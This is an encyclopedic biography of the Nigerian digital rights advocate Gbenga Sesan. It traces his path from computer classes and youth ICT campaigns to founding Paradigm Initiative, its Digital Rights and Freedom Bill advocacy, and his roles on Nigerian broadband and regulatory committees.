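# Gbenga Sesan: Nigerian digital rights advocate and founder of Paradigm Initiative

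## How did an engineering student become Nigeria's first IT Youth Ambassador?

'Gbenga Sesan is a Nigerian engineer by training and the founder of Paradigm Initiative, a pan-African organisation that works on digital inclusion (helping people who lack access, money or skills start using digital technology) and digital rights (human rights online, such as privacy and free expression). He became known in 2001, when he earned the title of Nigeria's Information Technology Youth Ambassador through a web design contest. He has since also worked on internet and AI governance.

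He started out in ICT for development, the use of information and communication technology to improve incomes, education and public services in poorer communities. ICT covers computers, phones, the internet and the skills to use them. The field's largest forum in the early 2000s was the United Nations' World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which met in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005. Governments negotiated the texts, but companies and civil society groups joined the preparations, an arrangement known as multistakeholder.

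The Geneva meeting did not settle who should run the internet. As Ashaye, Oladejo and colleagues explain in *Global Process, Local Reality* (2005), delegates asked the UN Secretary-General to set up a working group that, before the Tunis summit, would define internet governance, list the policy issues it raised and propose roles for governments, companies and civil society. The Tunis summit led to the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a yearly UN meeting where these groups discuss internet policy without making binding decisions.

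Few young Nigerians of the time could have followed such debates online from school. Sesan's 2003 article *Africa and the Digital Divide* said that hardly any public secondary school owned a computer for teaching, a few private schools did, and very few universities had an internet connection. Cybercafés had spread through the cities, where going online cost less than a dollar. Sesan was arguing a case and cited no survey, but national figures make his claim plausible. Ashoka's *Gbenga Sesan* (2008), a profile by a network that supports social entrepreneurs, estimated that Nigeria had about 500,000 computers in 2003 for more than 120 million people.

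### School, university and the first classes

Sesan traces his career to a day in 1991 at Federal Government College, Idoani, a secondary school in southern Nigeria. The school had just received two computers, and the principal housed them in half of his office. According to Sesan's book *The Paradigm Initiative Story* (2025), he went to see them, aged 13, and the teacher in charge turned him away, saying "computers are not for people like you". Classmates who had a computer at home were let in. Thieves stole both machines a few months later. Ashoka and several news outlets have repeated the story, all relying on Sesan's account, which has been consistent for well over a decade.

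After leaving school in 1994, Sesan enrolled at Newlight Computers Limited, a training school in Akure where beginners spent their first weeks on typewriters. Sesan says one of the owners caught him restarting a computer he wasn't allowed to touch, then gave up weekends to teach him to use it properly.

In October 1995 Sesan went to Obafemi Awolowo University in Ile-Ife to study electronic and electrical engineering. The university was then connecting its first computer networks to the internet. Students could book 30 minutes at a time, and he signed in under variations of his name to get more time. A six-month lecturers' strike in 1996 and the protests that followed interrupted teaching for about a year. He stayed on the half-empty campus, where there was no queue for the computers.

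Sesan spent his compulsory six-month industrial placement, in his fourth year, at a computing firm founded by James Sotomi, a graduate of the same university. Sesan and the newspaper BusinessDay call the firm Neural Technologies Limited. ICTworks' *The Formative Years of Gbenga Sesan* (2012), an interview-based profile, calls it "Neural Technology Limited", which looks like a slip, and puts the placement in his third year. Sotomi gave him a manual on HTML, the language used to write web pages. Sesan returned it after three days and was given his first website to design. He later presented a project to a Nigerian subsidiary of Shell. When the six months ended, he asked to stay on without pay so that he could keep learning and bring the firm work from campus.

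Back at the university, he began teaching a course called Web Page Design 2000, which cost each student 2,000 naira. ICTworks reports 12 students in the first group, and BusinessDay reports about 16. The fees were enough to cover his accommodation and a few other needs. With his roommates Ogemdi Ike and Tope Soremi, he turned the classes into a small business that also digitised yearbooks for student groups. After he promised to teach computer skills, his classmates elected him chairman of the Electronic Club, which looked after the department's computers. As chairman, he had a reason to write to senior people in the Nigerian computer industry, and some of them became his mentors.

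Biographies disagree on whether Sesan graduated in 2001 or 2002, but 2001 is better supported. Sesan dates his university years 1995 to 2001, and ICTworks placed the ambassador contest "just after graduation in 2001". Both statements were made long after the event, so the letters that Sesan reprints are stronger evidence. Before his final examinations, he wrote to Simi Nwogugu, who ran the youth non-profit Junior Achievement of Nigeria. He told her that he would finish in April and wanted to begin national service, the year of work that Nigeria requires of its graduates, straight away. Nwogugu invited him to the office in "the week of May 7" and told him to plan on starting around 15 May. The letters bear no year, but her wording suggests 2001, when 7 May was a Monday, rather than 2002, when it was a Tuesday. On 30 October 2001 he told friends about an idea he had had that morning on the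 bus to work, so he had apparently started working by then. Five years of study from October 1995, plus a year of closures, would also have ended in 2001.

The main evidence for 2002 also comes from Sesan, who writes that he started at Junior Achievement in June 2002. Yet he counts six years there before he resigned in February 2007, which was less than five years after June 2002. Perhaps he arrived in May 2001, spent his service year there, as ICTworks reports, and joined the regular staff in June 2002. The university may also have conferred the degree after his last examination, which would explain why both years appear. Without a university record, the date remains slightly uncertain, but 2001 is the one to use for the end of his studies.

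### What the ambassador title was

A private company awarded the title. Sesan wrote in 2003 that the Executive Cyberschuul, an IT training institute in Lagos, had led a search for capable young Nigerians through its Promising Young Web Developer Competition, which ended in the award of "Nigeria's Information Technology Youth Ambassador". The institute's head, the engineer Titi Omo-Ettu, wanted to offer young people affordable training. The winner received 100,000 naira, the title, and sponsorship for a training tour of Nigerian universities.

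The ambassadorship appears to have been a private award despite its national title, though later accounts make it sound more official. BusinessDay quotes a 2003 BBC report saying that "Nigeria" had appointed a youth as ambassador, and Al Jazeera's *My Nigeria* also describes an appointment. But the BBC passage, as quoted, names no ministry or agency, and Sesan's own article, written while he held the title, credits only the institute. Government bodies did support some of the youth campaigns he later ran, which may have contributed to the impression that the title was official.

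Ashoka gives Sesan's term as 2001 to 2003, and the BBC also reported a two-year term. The start date is slightly unclear because he won the contest in 2001 but told his friends that October that the formal honour would follow in January 2002. Edward Popoola, a fellow volunteer, had succeeded him by the time of a national ICT conference in 2004.

The ambassador travelled to speak and teach. Ashaye and colleagues describe Popoola's task as spreading the news about information technology among the young, mostly by accepting invitations to speak at universities, polytechnics and colleges. Sesan also taught people to use computers. The BBC reported that he hoped to help more than 4,000 young people learn new ICT skills in his two years, and that he had no computer of his own. He told ICTworks that when he visited his old school in Idoani, the teacher who had once sent him away gave the vote of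 thanks.

### The ITU fellowship and the summit campaigns

A second opportunity came that year from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. One of Sesan's lecturers, Professor G. O. Ajayi, was looking for a student who could write about ICT, youth and national development, and two older students referred him to Sesan. In *How the ITU Youth Fellowship inspired my career*, Sesan says he handed in the essay without knowing Ajayi would enter it in an ITU competition. In July 2001 Ajayi emailed to say that Sesan, who had never left Nigeria, had won and should get a passport.

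The prize was a fellowship to ITU's first Youth Forum, held with the agency's Africa 2001 telecommunications fair. ITU's *Youth Forum* (2001) announced that the forum would run from 12 to 16 November in Midrand, near Johannesburg, to prepare future technology leaders. Sesan remembers 108 fellows, a man and a woman from each of 54 countries. A later instalment of ITU's *Youth Forum* (2001) mentioned 96 winning essays, and ITU's report after the event said 85 people took part in Johannesburg. ITU (2002) quoted its Secretary-General giving the same figure to the fellows when they met President Thabo Mbeki in Pretoria on 15 November. The safer figure for attendance is 85, and Sesan's 108 may be the number of places on offer.

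The contacts Sesan made mattered more to his career than the week in Johannesburg. He met Ghana's ICT Youth Ambassador there, and their emails led to the African Youth Initiative, which launched a school ICT club scheme in Ghana. ITU then invited him to speak about young people at the African preparatory meeting for WSIS in Bamako, Mali, in May 2002. Organisers of the summit's Youth Caucus, through which young people contributed their views to the negotiations, read about him on his website and asked him to join. Some years later, in a statement for an ITU scholarship programme, Sesan credited the fellowship with turning "a shy young man from rural Nigeria" into a contributor to the field worldwide.

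The caucus wanted each country to hold its own youth consultation. Sesan and other volunteers ran Nigeria's, called "Policy Train", in October 2003, with meetings in Port Harcourt, Kano and Lagos. They explained the summit, handed out questionnaires and gave basic computer lessons, partly in local languages. In Zaura Babba, a village about 20 kilometres from Kano, many people saw a computer for the first time, and the team put up a one-page website for the community. The answers went into a declaration calling for the government to make ICT access a top priority and include young people in national policy.

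Accounts differ on how many people took part. Three weeks after the last meeting, Sesan (2003), in *Nigerian Youth Declaration on the WSIS*, reported 113 young participants and more than 200 villagers. Two years later Soremi wrote of over 400, and in 2006 an account in the magazine eGov gave a figure of over 500. Sesan's count is the most precise and the closest to the event. The questionnaires showed how far the summit was from ordinary concerns. About 66% of respondents had never heard of WSIS before the meeting, and 57% did not know that Nigeria had a national IT policy. Awareness was probably lower still among young Nigerians in general, since the respondents had chosen to attend a meeting on the subject.

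The second campaign, in 2005, went to rural areas. Sesan led it with Titi Akinsanmi, a friend from university. Volunteers worked in eight states (Anambra, Enugu, Imo, Kaduna, Kano, Katsina, Lagos and Oyo) and in the Federal Capital Territory around Abuja. According to Sesan's later accounts, the campaign trained more than 400 young people in ten months. Contemporary reports make that total plausible. Ashaye and colleagues recorded over 300 people at a conference in Katsina State, about 103 in the village of Mashi and more than 145 at a three-day programme in Badagry, near Lagos.

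Some of this training was closer to demonstration. At Mashi, the volunteers set up their computers in the open on market day and showed villagers how to use them from 3 p.m. to 8 p.m. In a village in Enugu State, where Sesan led the workshop, the high point came when people saw their own photographs on the screen seconds after they were taken. The organisers reported that low literacy slowed everything down, that teaching had to be in local languages, and that money for a return visit was hard to find.

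Sesan edited and partly wrote *Global Process, Local Reality*, the volunteers' record of both campaigns, which was funded by the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation. Global Voices' *Nigeria* (2005) includes the invitation to the book's public presentation that November, together with a 20-minute documentary on the young Nigerians at the summit. The book is better evidence of what the campaigners did than of how much difference the campaigns made, because they wrote it themselves.

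### Junior Achievement and the Lagos Digital Village

Sesan did all of this as a volunteer, alongside his job at Junior Achievement of Nigeria. By January 2003 he was leading what became the Lagos Digital Village, a training centre in the Ebute Metta district of Lagos. Microsoft funded it, Junior Achievement ran it and the Lagos State Government supported it. The centre offered free computer training and mentoring to young people who could not afford commercial computer schools like the one he had attended in Akure. The 2005 book lists him as the centre's programme manager, so recollection is not the only evidence for his role.

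The centre stood in a single district, and it increasingly bothered him that anyone who wanted a place had to travel there. In his own time he was teaching in poorer neighbourhoods, including Ajegunle, a large informal settlement in Lagos. Sesan recalls people there asking whether computer skills could earn them enough to send a younger sister to school. On 13 February 2007 he resigned, with $4,000 in savings, to turn Paradigm Initiative Nigeria, until then only a name for his volunteer projects, into a full-time organisation.

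## How did Paradigm Initiative grow from computer classes into a digital rights organisation?

Paradigm Initiative, which keeps the abbreviation PIN from its first name, Paradigm Initiative Nigeria, began as an online network that connected volunteers willing to teach computer skills with young people who wanted to learn. Sources differ on when it started. Ashoka says in one passage that Sesan set up the network in 2000, and in another only that it existed by 2001. Sesan mentioned PIN in his 2003 article on the digital divide. Later accounts, including ITRealms (2018), usually give 2007, the year he left Junior Achievement to run it full time. PIN was most likely an informal network from 2000 or 2001, while Sesan was studying or working elsewhere, and an organisation from 2007.

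PIN became known for its classes in Ajegunle, a settlement in Lagos. Their start date is also uncertain, but they probably began around 2007, several years after the ambassador tour that took Sesan there and prompted them. The African Leadership Institute's *Digital skills and citizens' digital rights* describes the programme, Ajegunle.org, as the community project of a fellowship he held in 2007. By 2008 it had trained only 75 people, the equivalent of three classes, and Sesan was proposing a new class every quarter. Ashoka's account, however, seems to place both the tour and the first class in 2001.

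### The Ajegunle classes

Many of the young people Sesan met in Ajegunle wanted to be pop stars or footballers, careers that had made a few locals famous. To check his impressions, he surveyed 242 people. More than 40 percent could use a computer, but fewer than 10 percent owned one. Almost all thought ICT could improve their income, but few knew how. The volunteers had faced a different problem in rural villages, where many people had never seen a computer.

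PIN did not need its own building because it used cybercafés in Ajegunle that had too few customers. Sesan persuaded the owners to lease him their computers for a small fee, and thirteen volunteers taught the classes. Sesan chose the first 25 trainees by asking what they planned to do with the skills, and their training depended on their answers. Some learned graphic design, and others learned to keep a small business's accounts on a spreadsheet.

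The six-week course gave trainees two weeks each on computer skills, running a business and the problems of their community. The volunteers then mentored them for six months to two years, though Ashoka elsewhere puts the limit at six months. PIN also placed trainees as interns with employers such as the courier company DHL, the airline Arik and the British Deputy High Commission in Lagos.

In return, each trainee signed a pledge on enrolling to teach five other people, put 20 percent of their earnings into their own business and pay another 10 percent to keep the programme going. The 25 trainees in the first class taught 106 people, or 85 percent of the 125 they had promised to teach. It is unclear how much those people learned, because Ashoka does not say how long the trainees taught them or whether anyone tested them afterwards.

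Early employment results were promising. Of the first 25 trainees, eight were working as interns, nine had had their internships extended and were being considered for permanent jobs, and two had completed higher education. If those groups do not overlap, six trainees remain, and Ashoka does not say what happened to them. It also does not mention anyone who already had a permanent job.

All these figures come from the programme itself, through a network that had just elected Sesan as a fellow. There was no comparison group, and because Sesan had picked people with a clear plan, some of them might have found work without the course. The African Leadership Institute later named two former trainees who had done well, Famous Onokurefe at the accounting firm KPMG Nigeria and Esther Olatunde at the software company Intercom, but we can't tell from two chosen examples how often trainees did as well.

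Sesan wanted local organisations to run the classes in other communities, while he helped with surveys, curricula and training. By 2008, six other communities had asked for the model, and four had registered their own websites. The 10 percent contributions were supposed to pay for part of this growth, but they probably could not have paid for much because so many trainees were still on internships. PIN came to rely on outside funders, including Google, the Ford Foundation and the Rockefeller Foundation.

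### Why a training programme took up law

In its 2008 profile of Sesan, Ashoka described PIN as an organisation concerned with jobs and did not discuss surveillance or censorship. In 2015, PIN was helping to draft a national law on both.

Cybercrime was probably part of what led Paradigm Initiative from computer classes to digital rights. Ashoka had noted that many young Nigerians who regularly went online did so for recreation or fraud, which was a problem for a programme based in cybercafés. The Internet Governance Forum's *Sesan 'Gbenga (Mr), Paradigm Initiative, Nigeria*, a short biography written before the organisation changed its name, lists MISSPIN, a public campaign against cybercrime, alongside Ajegunle.org.

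Nigeria passed a Cybercrimes Act in 2015, and officials then used its "cyberstalking" section against journalists, according to *The State of Digital Rights in Nigeria* (2026), a report by the French lawyers' organisation Avocats Sans Frontières France. The court of the West African bloc ECOWAS later found that the section violated the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights. Legislators also proposed a Frivolous Petitions Bill, which Nigerians called the "Anti-Social Media Bill". Nigeria CommunicationsWeek's *Digital Rights & Freedom Bill* described the national outcry against it in 2016 and the arrest of another blogger.

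Sesan explained that year that PIN had been "cursing the darkness" by criticising harmful bills and now wanted to light a candle by proposing a good one. He also later argued in BusinessDay, with Mark Stephens, chair of the Global Network Initiative, an international body concerned with free expression and privacy in technology, that vague laws against cybercrime and terrorism discourage entrepreneurs from experimenting and technology companies from investing. PIN's digital rights work can be read as a continuation of its work in Ajegunle, because trainees who hoped to earn a living online needed an internet that the state could not arbitrarily close or monitor. However, neither Ashoka nor the African Leadership Institute explains when or why PIN decided to take up policy, and PIN continued to teach digital skills afterwards.

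### The Digital Rights and Freedom Bill

PIN and the NetRights Coalition, a group of allied organisations, conceived the bill in 2015, according to Techpoint Africa's *The Nigerian government does not seem very concerned about its citizens' rights*. Chukwuemeka Ujam, a member of the House of Representatives, sponsored it as HB 490. It had its first reading on 20 April 2016 and passed its second on 22 June, according to Nigeria CommunicationsWeek's *Digital Rights And Freedom Bill Passes Second Reading*. The House later passed the bill, and the Senate passed it on 13 March 2018.

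The original bill was meant to apply constitutional rights online. The clearest guide to its contents is the *Digital Rights and Freedom Bill 2019*, a version introduced in Nigeria's House of Representatives after the president rejected the original. Some wording may differ, but the 2019 bill's long title still carries the year 2017, which suggests that it reuses much of the earlier text.

The 2019 version required a court warrant before an internet company could hand over a user's private data, and the user had to be told of the request. Private organisations holding citizens' data had to publish how often the government asked for it. People could use tools to stay anonymous, although a court could order that they be identified. Heirs could inherit passwords, pictures and other digital property.

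The bill would have barred the government from making companies block or remove material without a court's permission. It would have allowed the government to restrict speech on grounds of national security only if the speaker intended to incite imminent violence, violence was likely, and the link between the speech and the violence was direct and immediate. People who believed that someone had defamed them online would have had to bring a civil case and could not have used state authority to intimidate the other party. This would have given bloggers some protection against arrest at the request of powerful people. The bill also prohibited hate speech.

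Other clauses covered equal treatment of internet traffic, internet lessons in schools, students' privacy and open government data. Some were very loosely worded. One made it illegal to deny people internet access "without providing adequate and acceptable reasons", a condition that a government planning a shutdown might easily claim to have met.

After the Senate vote, the bill stalled for almost 11 months. An unnamed source told Techpoint Africa that one clause needed rewording to match European Union standards and that the changes would need fresh approval. The source also said that the National Assembly's lawyers had become cautious because President Muhammadu Buhari had rejected 16 bills in October 2018. The Assembly sent him the bill on 5 February 2019.

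#### The president's refusal

The constitution gives a president 30 days to sign a bill or withhold assent, so Buhari had until 7 March. The Senate heard his letter of refusal on 20 March, 43 days after the bill was sent to him and almost a month after the presidential election, though he may have written it earlier. Two groups, the Digital Rights Lawyers Initiative and the Laws and Rights Awareness Initiative, had sued him for remaining silent past the deadline.

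Buhari objected that the bill covered "too many technical subjects" and dealt with none of them in depth. He gave surveillance, data protection and the lawful interception of communications as examples. He added that other bills on these subjects were already before the National Assembly, so signing this one could lead to duplication and conflicting laws.

In *Digital Rights and Freedom Bill*, an article for the business site Nairametrics, Adesoji (2019) thought the president might be right. Adesoji relied on a law firm's 2018 review, which found that the bill used "personal data" and "private data" interchangeably without defining either. The firm also objected that "service provider" had no definition, that the bill did not set out the duties of organisations handling data, and that a company with reasonable security might still be liable for a breach. Some of these drafting faults remained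 after the veto. The 2019 version still switches between "personal data" and "private data" within a few lines, and it also has two subsections numbered 9 in the same section.

Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian press freedom group, called the president's reasons illogical. In *MRA Criticizes President Buhari's Refusal to Assent to Digital Rights and Freedom* (2019), the group argued that the bill was meant to set out principles, and that later laws could regulate technical subjects such as surveillance or data in detail. The group also accused Buhari of waiting until after the election because he knew the decision would be unpopular.

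PIN made a similar objection to the argument about duplication. Its programme manager, Boye Adegoke, found it strange to reject a bill because it might conflict with proposals that were not yet law. He said in Nigeria CommunicationsWeek's *PI Decries President Buhari's Refusal to Assent to Digital Rights Bill* that a government agency had opposed the bill on this ground, but Media Rights Agenda said that the agencies involved in the legislative process had raised no objection. Both accounts could be true if the agency objected after the vote.

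Buhari's stronger objection was that the bill was too broad. A law can reasonably confine itself to principles, but courts need to know what its terms mean, and the bill was often vague while covering subjects from wiretaps to school lessons. His objection that it duplicated other bills was much weaker in 2019. Those bills were still pending and might never pass, and legislators could have adjusted them to fit a law already in force.

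Sesan called the refusal a setback but said the coalition's efforts were "not a lost cause". In BusinessDay, he and Stephens asked the National Assembly to answer the president's questions and send him a revised bill before its term ended that year, but it did not do so.

#### The later versions

The bill returned in the next Assembly as HB 98, sponsored by Mohammed Tahir Monguno. It passed its first reading in 2019, according to Nigeria CommunicationsWeek's *Digital Rights Bill passes First Reading at the House of Representatives*. By then, two other proposals were causing national outrage, one against false information online and the other against hate speech. Techpoint Africa's *Your online freedom is at risk* presented HB 98 as a remedy for both. Paradigm Initiative's own *Review of Digital Right and Freedom Bill* (2021) recommended improving the bill's quality as well as campaigning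 for it, but HB 98 never became law.

PIN tried again in 2024. That April, with Dutch government support, it met officials, companies and civil society groups in Abuja to review the bill. It also signed an agreement with Nigeria's National Human Rights Commission to campaign for digital rights, and Leadership's *Stakeholders Want Digital Rights, Freedom Bill Passed* reported that the two jointly called for the bill to be passed. Sesan said the new version included comments from government, civil society and business. Onwuaso's *Group Supports Digital Rights and Freedom Bill* reported that Chris Nwonta sponsored it in the House as HB 1739.

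In January 2026 HB 1739 was still awaiting its second reading, according to Avocats Sans Frontières France's list of 23 bills on digital matters. The original bill had passed that stage two months after its introduction. If HB 1739 is unfinished when the present Assembly's term ends in mid-2027, it would normally have to start again.

The old worry about duplication has also become more serious because Nigeria has had a Data Protection Act since 2023, with its own regulator and list of rights. In November 2025 PIN and two other organisations held a retreat in Lagos for members of the relevant Senate and House committees. The closing statement, Paradigm Initiative's *Legislators' Retreat on Strengthening Nigeria's Digital Future through Rights-Based Legislation* (2026), called for a careful review of the bill against the Data Protection Act and the Cybercrimes Act. The participants also wanted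 the Assembly to consider all pending bills on digital rights, technology and AI together, which could produce a more coherent law but could equally delay the bill.

Paradigm Initiative's *Assessing the Need for a National Action Plan on Digital Rights in Nigeria* (2025), by the legal scholar Lukman Abdulrauf and two co-authors, proposed a government plan to coordinate existing laws and prepare for a binding digital rights law. They found that many Nigerians understood their digital rights fairly well but did not know where to complain, or did not try. Unlike a law, a plan would not need to pass both chambers of the National Assembly, but it would give citizens less to rely on in court. Abdulrauf and his co-authors propose it only as a first step.

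### PIN today

PIN dropped "Nigeria" from its name in 2017 because it was expanding to other African countries, Sesan told YNaija. At that point it had five offices, all in Nigeria. The IGF's biography of Sesan lists offices in Cameroon, Kenya, Nigeria, Senegal, Zambia and Zimbabwe. The African Leadership Institute lists Ghana instead of Senegal, so the locations have probably changed.

PIN now does much more than training. It has helped develop proposals for digital rights laws in Cameroon, The Gambia, Malawi and Togo, and has taught members of parliament about digital rights in six countries, including Tanzania and Uganda. It has also challenged internet shutdowns around elections and intervened in disputes over digital identity schemes in Kenya and Nigeria.

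Its best-known publication is Londa, a yearly set of country reports on digital rights and inclusion. The 2025 edition covered 29 countries. Researchers scored each country out of 60 for compliance with African human rights standards, using 12 indicators such as internet shutdowns, data protection and child safety online. Global Voices' *The signal we cannot ignore* reports that Nigeria fell from 36 to 35, partly because telecommunications prices rose and the removal of online content remained opaque. Botswana rose from 28 to 35 after putting new laws on data protection and access to information into effect. Sudan, which is at war, fell from 21 to 20.

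Progress on one indicator can hide a serious problem on another in a country's total score. Egypt scored 38, more than Nigeria and as much as Senegal, after adopting an open data policy and a new AI strategy, but its laws still allow surveillance for indefinite periods. A yearly score can also become outdated. Zambia had a fairly stable 2025, but early in 2026 its government forced the postponement of RightsCon, a large international digital rights conference, less than a week before the opening. The country reports, which detail laws and incidents, are therefore more useful than the ranking.

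PIN launched the 2025 edition in Abidjan, Côte d'Ivoire, at its Digital Rights and Inclusion Forum, a yearly bilingual conference for people working on these issues across Africa.

PIN's latest reported reach is more than 1,300 participants in training, policy discussions and other meetings across 11 countries in the second quarter of 2026, according to Business Hallmark's *Paradigm Initiative Engages Over 1,300 Stakeholders in Digital Rights Drive Across Africa* (2026). Like the early Ajegunle numbers, this is PIN's own count, but it is a looser measure because it includes both people who completed a course and people who attended a single policy discussion.

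Sesan still leads the organisation, although he said in 2016 that he would hand over the top job at the end of 2017. That would have fitted his earlier hope of seeing the Ajegunle model spread without him. ITRealms described him as executive director in March 2018, and he held the same post when he responded to Buhari's refusal a year later. Okonji's *How Paradigm Initiative Shaped Digital Rights Inclusion across Africa in 2025* again named him as executive director in May 2026 and quoted him on the organisation's annual report. His reasons for staying are unclear.

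## Which public committees, fellowships, boards and honours mark his career?

Alongside his work at Junior Achievement and PIN, Sesan advised United Nations bodies and two Nigerian presidents, held several fellowships and received many awards. A government report confirms his place on the broadband committee, and several awarding bodies confirm the honours they gave him. Much of the rest comes from standard biographies that repeat each other almost word for word, so their agreement adds little evidence.

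| Years | Post or award | Body |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–2006 | Vice-chair, African Technical Advisory Committee | UN Economic Commission for Africa |
| 2006 | Member, task force on restructuring ICT agencies | Nigerian presidency |
| 2006 | YES scholarship | ITU, with Nokia as sponsor |
| 2007 | Archbishop Desmond Tutu Leadership Fellowship | African Leadership Institute |
| From 2008 | Ashoka Fellowship | Ashoka |
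| 2008–2012 | Member, Committee of eLeaders on Youth and ICT | United Nations |
| 2010 | New Leaders for Tomorrow fellowship | Crans Montana Forum |
| 2012–2013 | Member, Presidential Committee on Broadband | Nigerian presidency |
| By 2014 | Member, later described as fellow | Cyber Stewards Network |
| 2014 | Social Entrepreneur of the Year | Schwab Foundation |
| From 2018 | Member, advisory network | Freedom Online Coalition |
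| 2019–2021 | Non-resident practitioner fellow | Stanford's Digital Civil Society Lab |

### Advice to the UN and the presidency

Sesan was vice-chair of the UN Economic Commission for Africa's technical advisory committee on ICT from 2004 to 2006, according to Ashoka. His term overlapped with his campaigns before the Tunis summit. His biographies do not describe what he did in the post.

The sources give only slightly more detail about the eLeaders committee. Koba (2022), in *Gbenga Sesan, a Nigerian social entrepreneur in the IGF inaugural leadership panel*, dates his membership to 2008 to 2012 and describes young experts from different regions discussing what young people could contribute to ICT worldwide. Koba mentions no resulting decision.

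#### The attempt to merge the regulators

The 2006 task force had a more definite job. The Nigerian Communications Commission (NCC) regulated telecommunications, the National Broadcasting Commission (NBC) regulated radio and television, and NITDA promoted information technology. Their work overlapped as phones began to carry television and internet traffic.

The secretary to the government, U. J. Ekaette, inaugurated the task force on 29 August 2006, and the Internet Governance Forum describes Sesan as its youngest member. Its members were to study what each agency did, judge whether common rules were workable and consider the effects of regulating content and infrastructure separately. ITEdgeNews' *NITDA SGF U.J. Ekaette* described these terms as a sign that the NBC would lose its role, and NITDA as vulnerable because no law backed it. NITDA's first director general, Gabriel Ajayi, was the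 lecturer who had entered Sesan's essay in the ITU competition.

The task force recommended merging the NCC and NBC, according to Lanre Ajayi, an internet industry representative who sat on it. Uzor (2010), in *ICT stakeholders resent delay in NCC, NBC merger*, reported that the government did not adopt the recommendation because President Olusegun Obasanjo was about to leave office. Titi Omo-Ettu, who had created Sesan's ambassador title and by then led an association of telecommunications companies, thought officials also backed away because the report showed that the merger would take more work than they had expected.

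The idea came back several times. Nigeria's draft ICT policy, which lists the task force's report among its references, proposed a single regulator built on the NCC. In August 2012 President Goodluck Jonathan's cabinet approved the merger in principle, over the objections of the Ministry of Information. The merger still needed a new law, according to Nigeria CommunicationsWeek's *FEC Approves Merger of NCC/NBC*.

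Jonathan's government then reversed its position. A committee under Steve Oronsaye, a former head of the civil service, had proposed putting the NCC, the NBC and postal regulation under one authority. The government rejected this in its formal reply, The Tide's *FG Rejects Govt Media, Regulatory Bodies' Merger* (2014) reported. It also kept NITDA as a separate agency, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Federal Government Rejects Proposals to Merge Government Media, Regulatory Bodies*.

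Twenty years after the task force began work, its main recommendation remains unfulfilled. President Bola Tinubu ordered the full implementation of Oronsaye's report in 2024. *Oronsaye report*, by Jimoh, Mac-Leva and Martins, included the NCC and NBC among the agencies Oronsaye had recommended merging, but omitted them from its itemised list of mergers to be carried out. A column in TheCable, *An urgent message for president Tinubu and the national assembly*, noted that the information minister had hardly mentioned them. The NBC was still a separate regulator in Chambers' legal guide *Merger Control 2025* (2025), and the NCC was still regulating telecommunications in 2026.

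#### The broadband plan

Jonathan inaugurated the Presidential Committee on Broadband on 20 September 2012. Sesan's biographies date his membership to August 2012 or to 2013, probably because he was appointed a month before the inauguration and the committee's report came out the following year. *Nigeria's National Broadband Plan 2013* lists 17 committee members, including executives from Google Nigeria, MTN and First Bank. Sesan was the only member from a civil society organisation.

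The committee defined broadband as a connection of at least 1.5 megabits per second that could handle demanding content in real time. It estimated that between 4 and 6 percent of Nigerians had broadband and set a target of a fivefold increase, to about 30 percent by 2018. Mobile networks would provide most of the increase, with 3G or better reaching 80 percent of the population. The committee wanted states to waive their fees for laying cable, operators to share their fibre, and the government to complete the merger of the regulators. It priced fibre rings at $340 million for the states and $495 million for 33 state capitals, but gave a total of $795 million, which is $40 million too low.

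The committee called for a comprehensive cybersecurity law that would cover cyber-bullying and online defamation as well as fraud and hacking, a recommendation in some tension with PIN's later work. The Cybercrimes Act, with its cyberstalking section, followed two years later. The plan was a collective document, so it does not show what Sesan thought of this recommendation. It would also have required authorities to get a high court order before taking enforcement action against network infrastructure, a safeguard closer to those in PIN's digital rights bill.

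When Jonathan received the plan, he promised to implement it in full, Agande reported in the newspaper Vanguard. In July 2013 the communications technology minister inaugurated a 19-member Broadband Council, which the committee had proposed to check progress. TechCabal's *CommTech Minister Inaugurates Broadband Council* (2013) joked that even a hard-won broadband policy needed a committee to carry it out.

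Whether the plan succeeded depends on what counts as broadband. The Habari Network's *Nigeria to raise broadband penetration from 37.8% to over 70%* (2019) reported that the plan had met its 30 percent target. Babatunde Okunoye, PIN's research officer, had concluded in 2018 that it had failed. His policy brief *Nigeria's National Broadband Plan*, which does not mention Sesan's part in the plan, objected that the NCC's figure of 22 to 27 percent covered only mobile connections. Including fixed broadband would change the total little, because it reached just 0.1 percent of Nigerians.

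Okunoye's point about speed was stronger. He cited one industry leader's estimate that only about 10 percent of Nigerians had broadband as the plan defined it. The NCC's count therefore doesn't show whether the plan met its own standard. The fibre programme clearly fell short. Nigeria had 38,000 of the 120,000 kilometres of city fibre it needed, and states were charging 1,500 to 6,000 naira a metre for permission to lay cable, when the official rate was 145 naira.

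A second broadband plan, for 2020 to 2025, aimed for 70 percent penetration. Penetration had reached 51.97 percent when the plan expired, and operators were still asking for a replacement four months later, according to Arise News' *Telecom operators push for new broadband plan* (2026).

The Internet Governance Forum says Sesan also advised the World Health Organization on privacy early in the coronavirus pandemic, and the World Economic Forum on a project to help businesses write data policies that respect people's rights. In August 2022, Koba described the World Economic Forum work as current.

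### Fellowships and short courses

ITU's YES scholarship paid for Sesan to take two courses, one on science, technology and innovation policy at Harvard and one on social entrepreneurship at Stanford. Most winners took only one, but the organisers made an exception for him. He wrote in his statement for ITU that the Harvard course helped him in his interviews with Ashoka, and that he went to Stanford immediately after them. He credited the Stanford course with helping PIN to earn income and depend less on grants. Any such change did not last, because PIN later came to rely on outside funders.

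The Harvard and Stanford courses were executive education, short programmes for working professionals that do not lead to a degree. His biographies list others at Oxford, Lagos Business School, Santa Clara University, the University of the Pacific and the New York Group for Technology Transfer. ITU's page misleadingly puts the Harvard and Stanford courses under "Highest degree obtained". The African Leadership Institute correctly lists them separately from his engineering BSc, the only degree his biographies mention.

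In 2007, the African Leadership Institute awarded him its Tutu fellowship, a leadership programme for Africans already established in their fields. His community project for the fellowship was the Ajegunle classes. Ashoka elected him a fellow the next year, and he planned to spend three years developing versions of the classes that other communities could copy.

PIN took the training to other places. By 2017 it had centres in Aba, Ajegunle and Kano, a ten-week course and a version for secondary schools, according to the Schwab Foundation. But PIN appears to have run the centres itself, although Sesan had hoped local organisations would run them.

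Besides his fellowship from the Crans Montana Forum, which holds international conferences for political and business leaders, the Internet Governance Forum lists fellowships from Our Common Future and Santa Clara University's GSBI in 2010, Cordes in 2011 and the Global Network for Africa's Prosperity in 2012. The Santa Clara fellowship probably accounts for his executive course there. It is unclear what the others led to.

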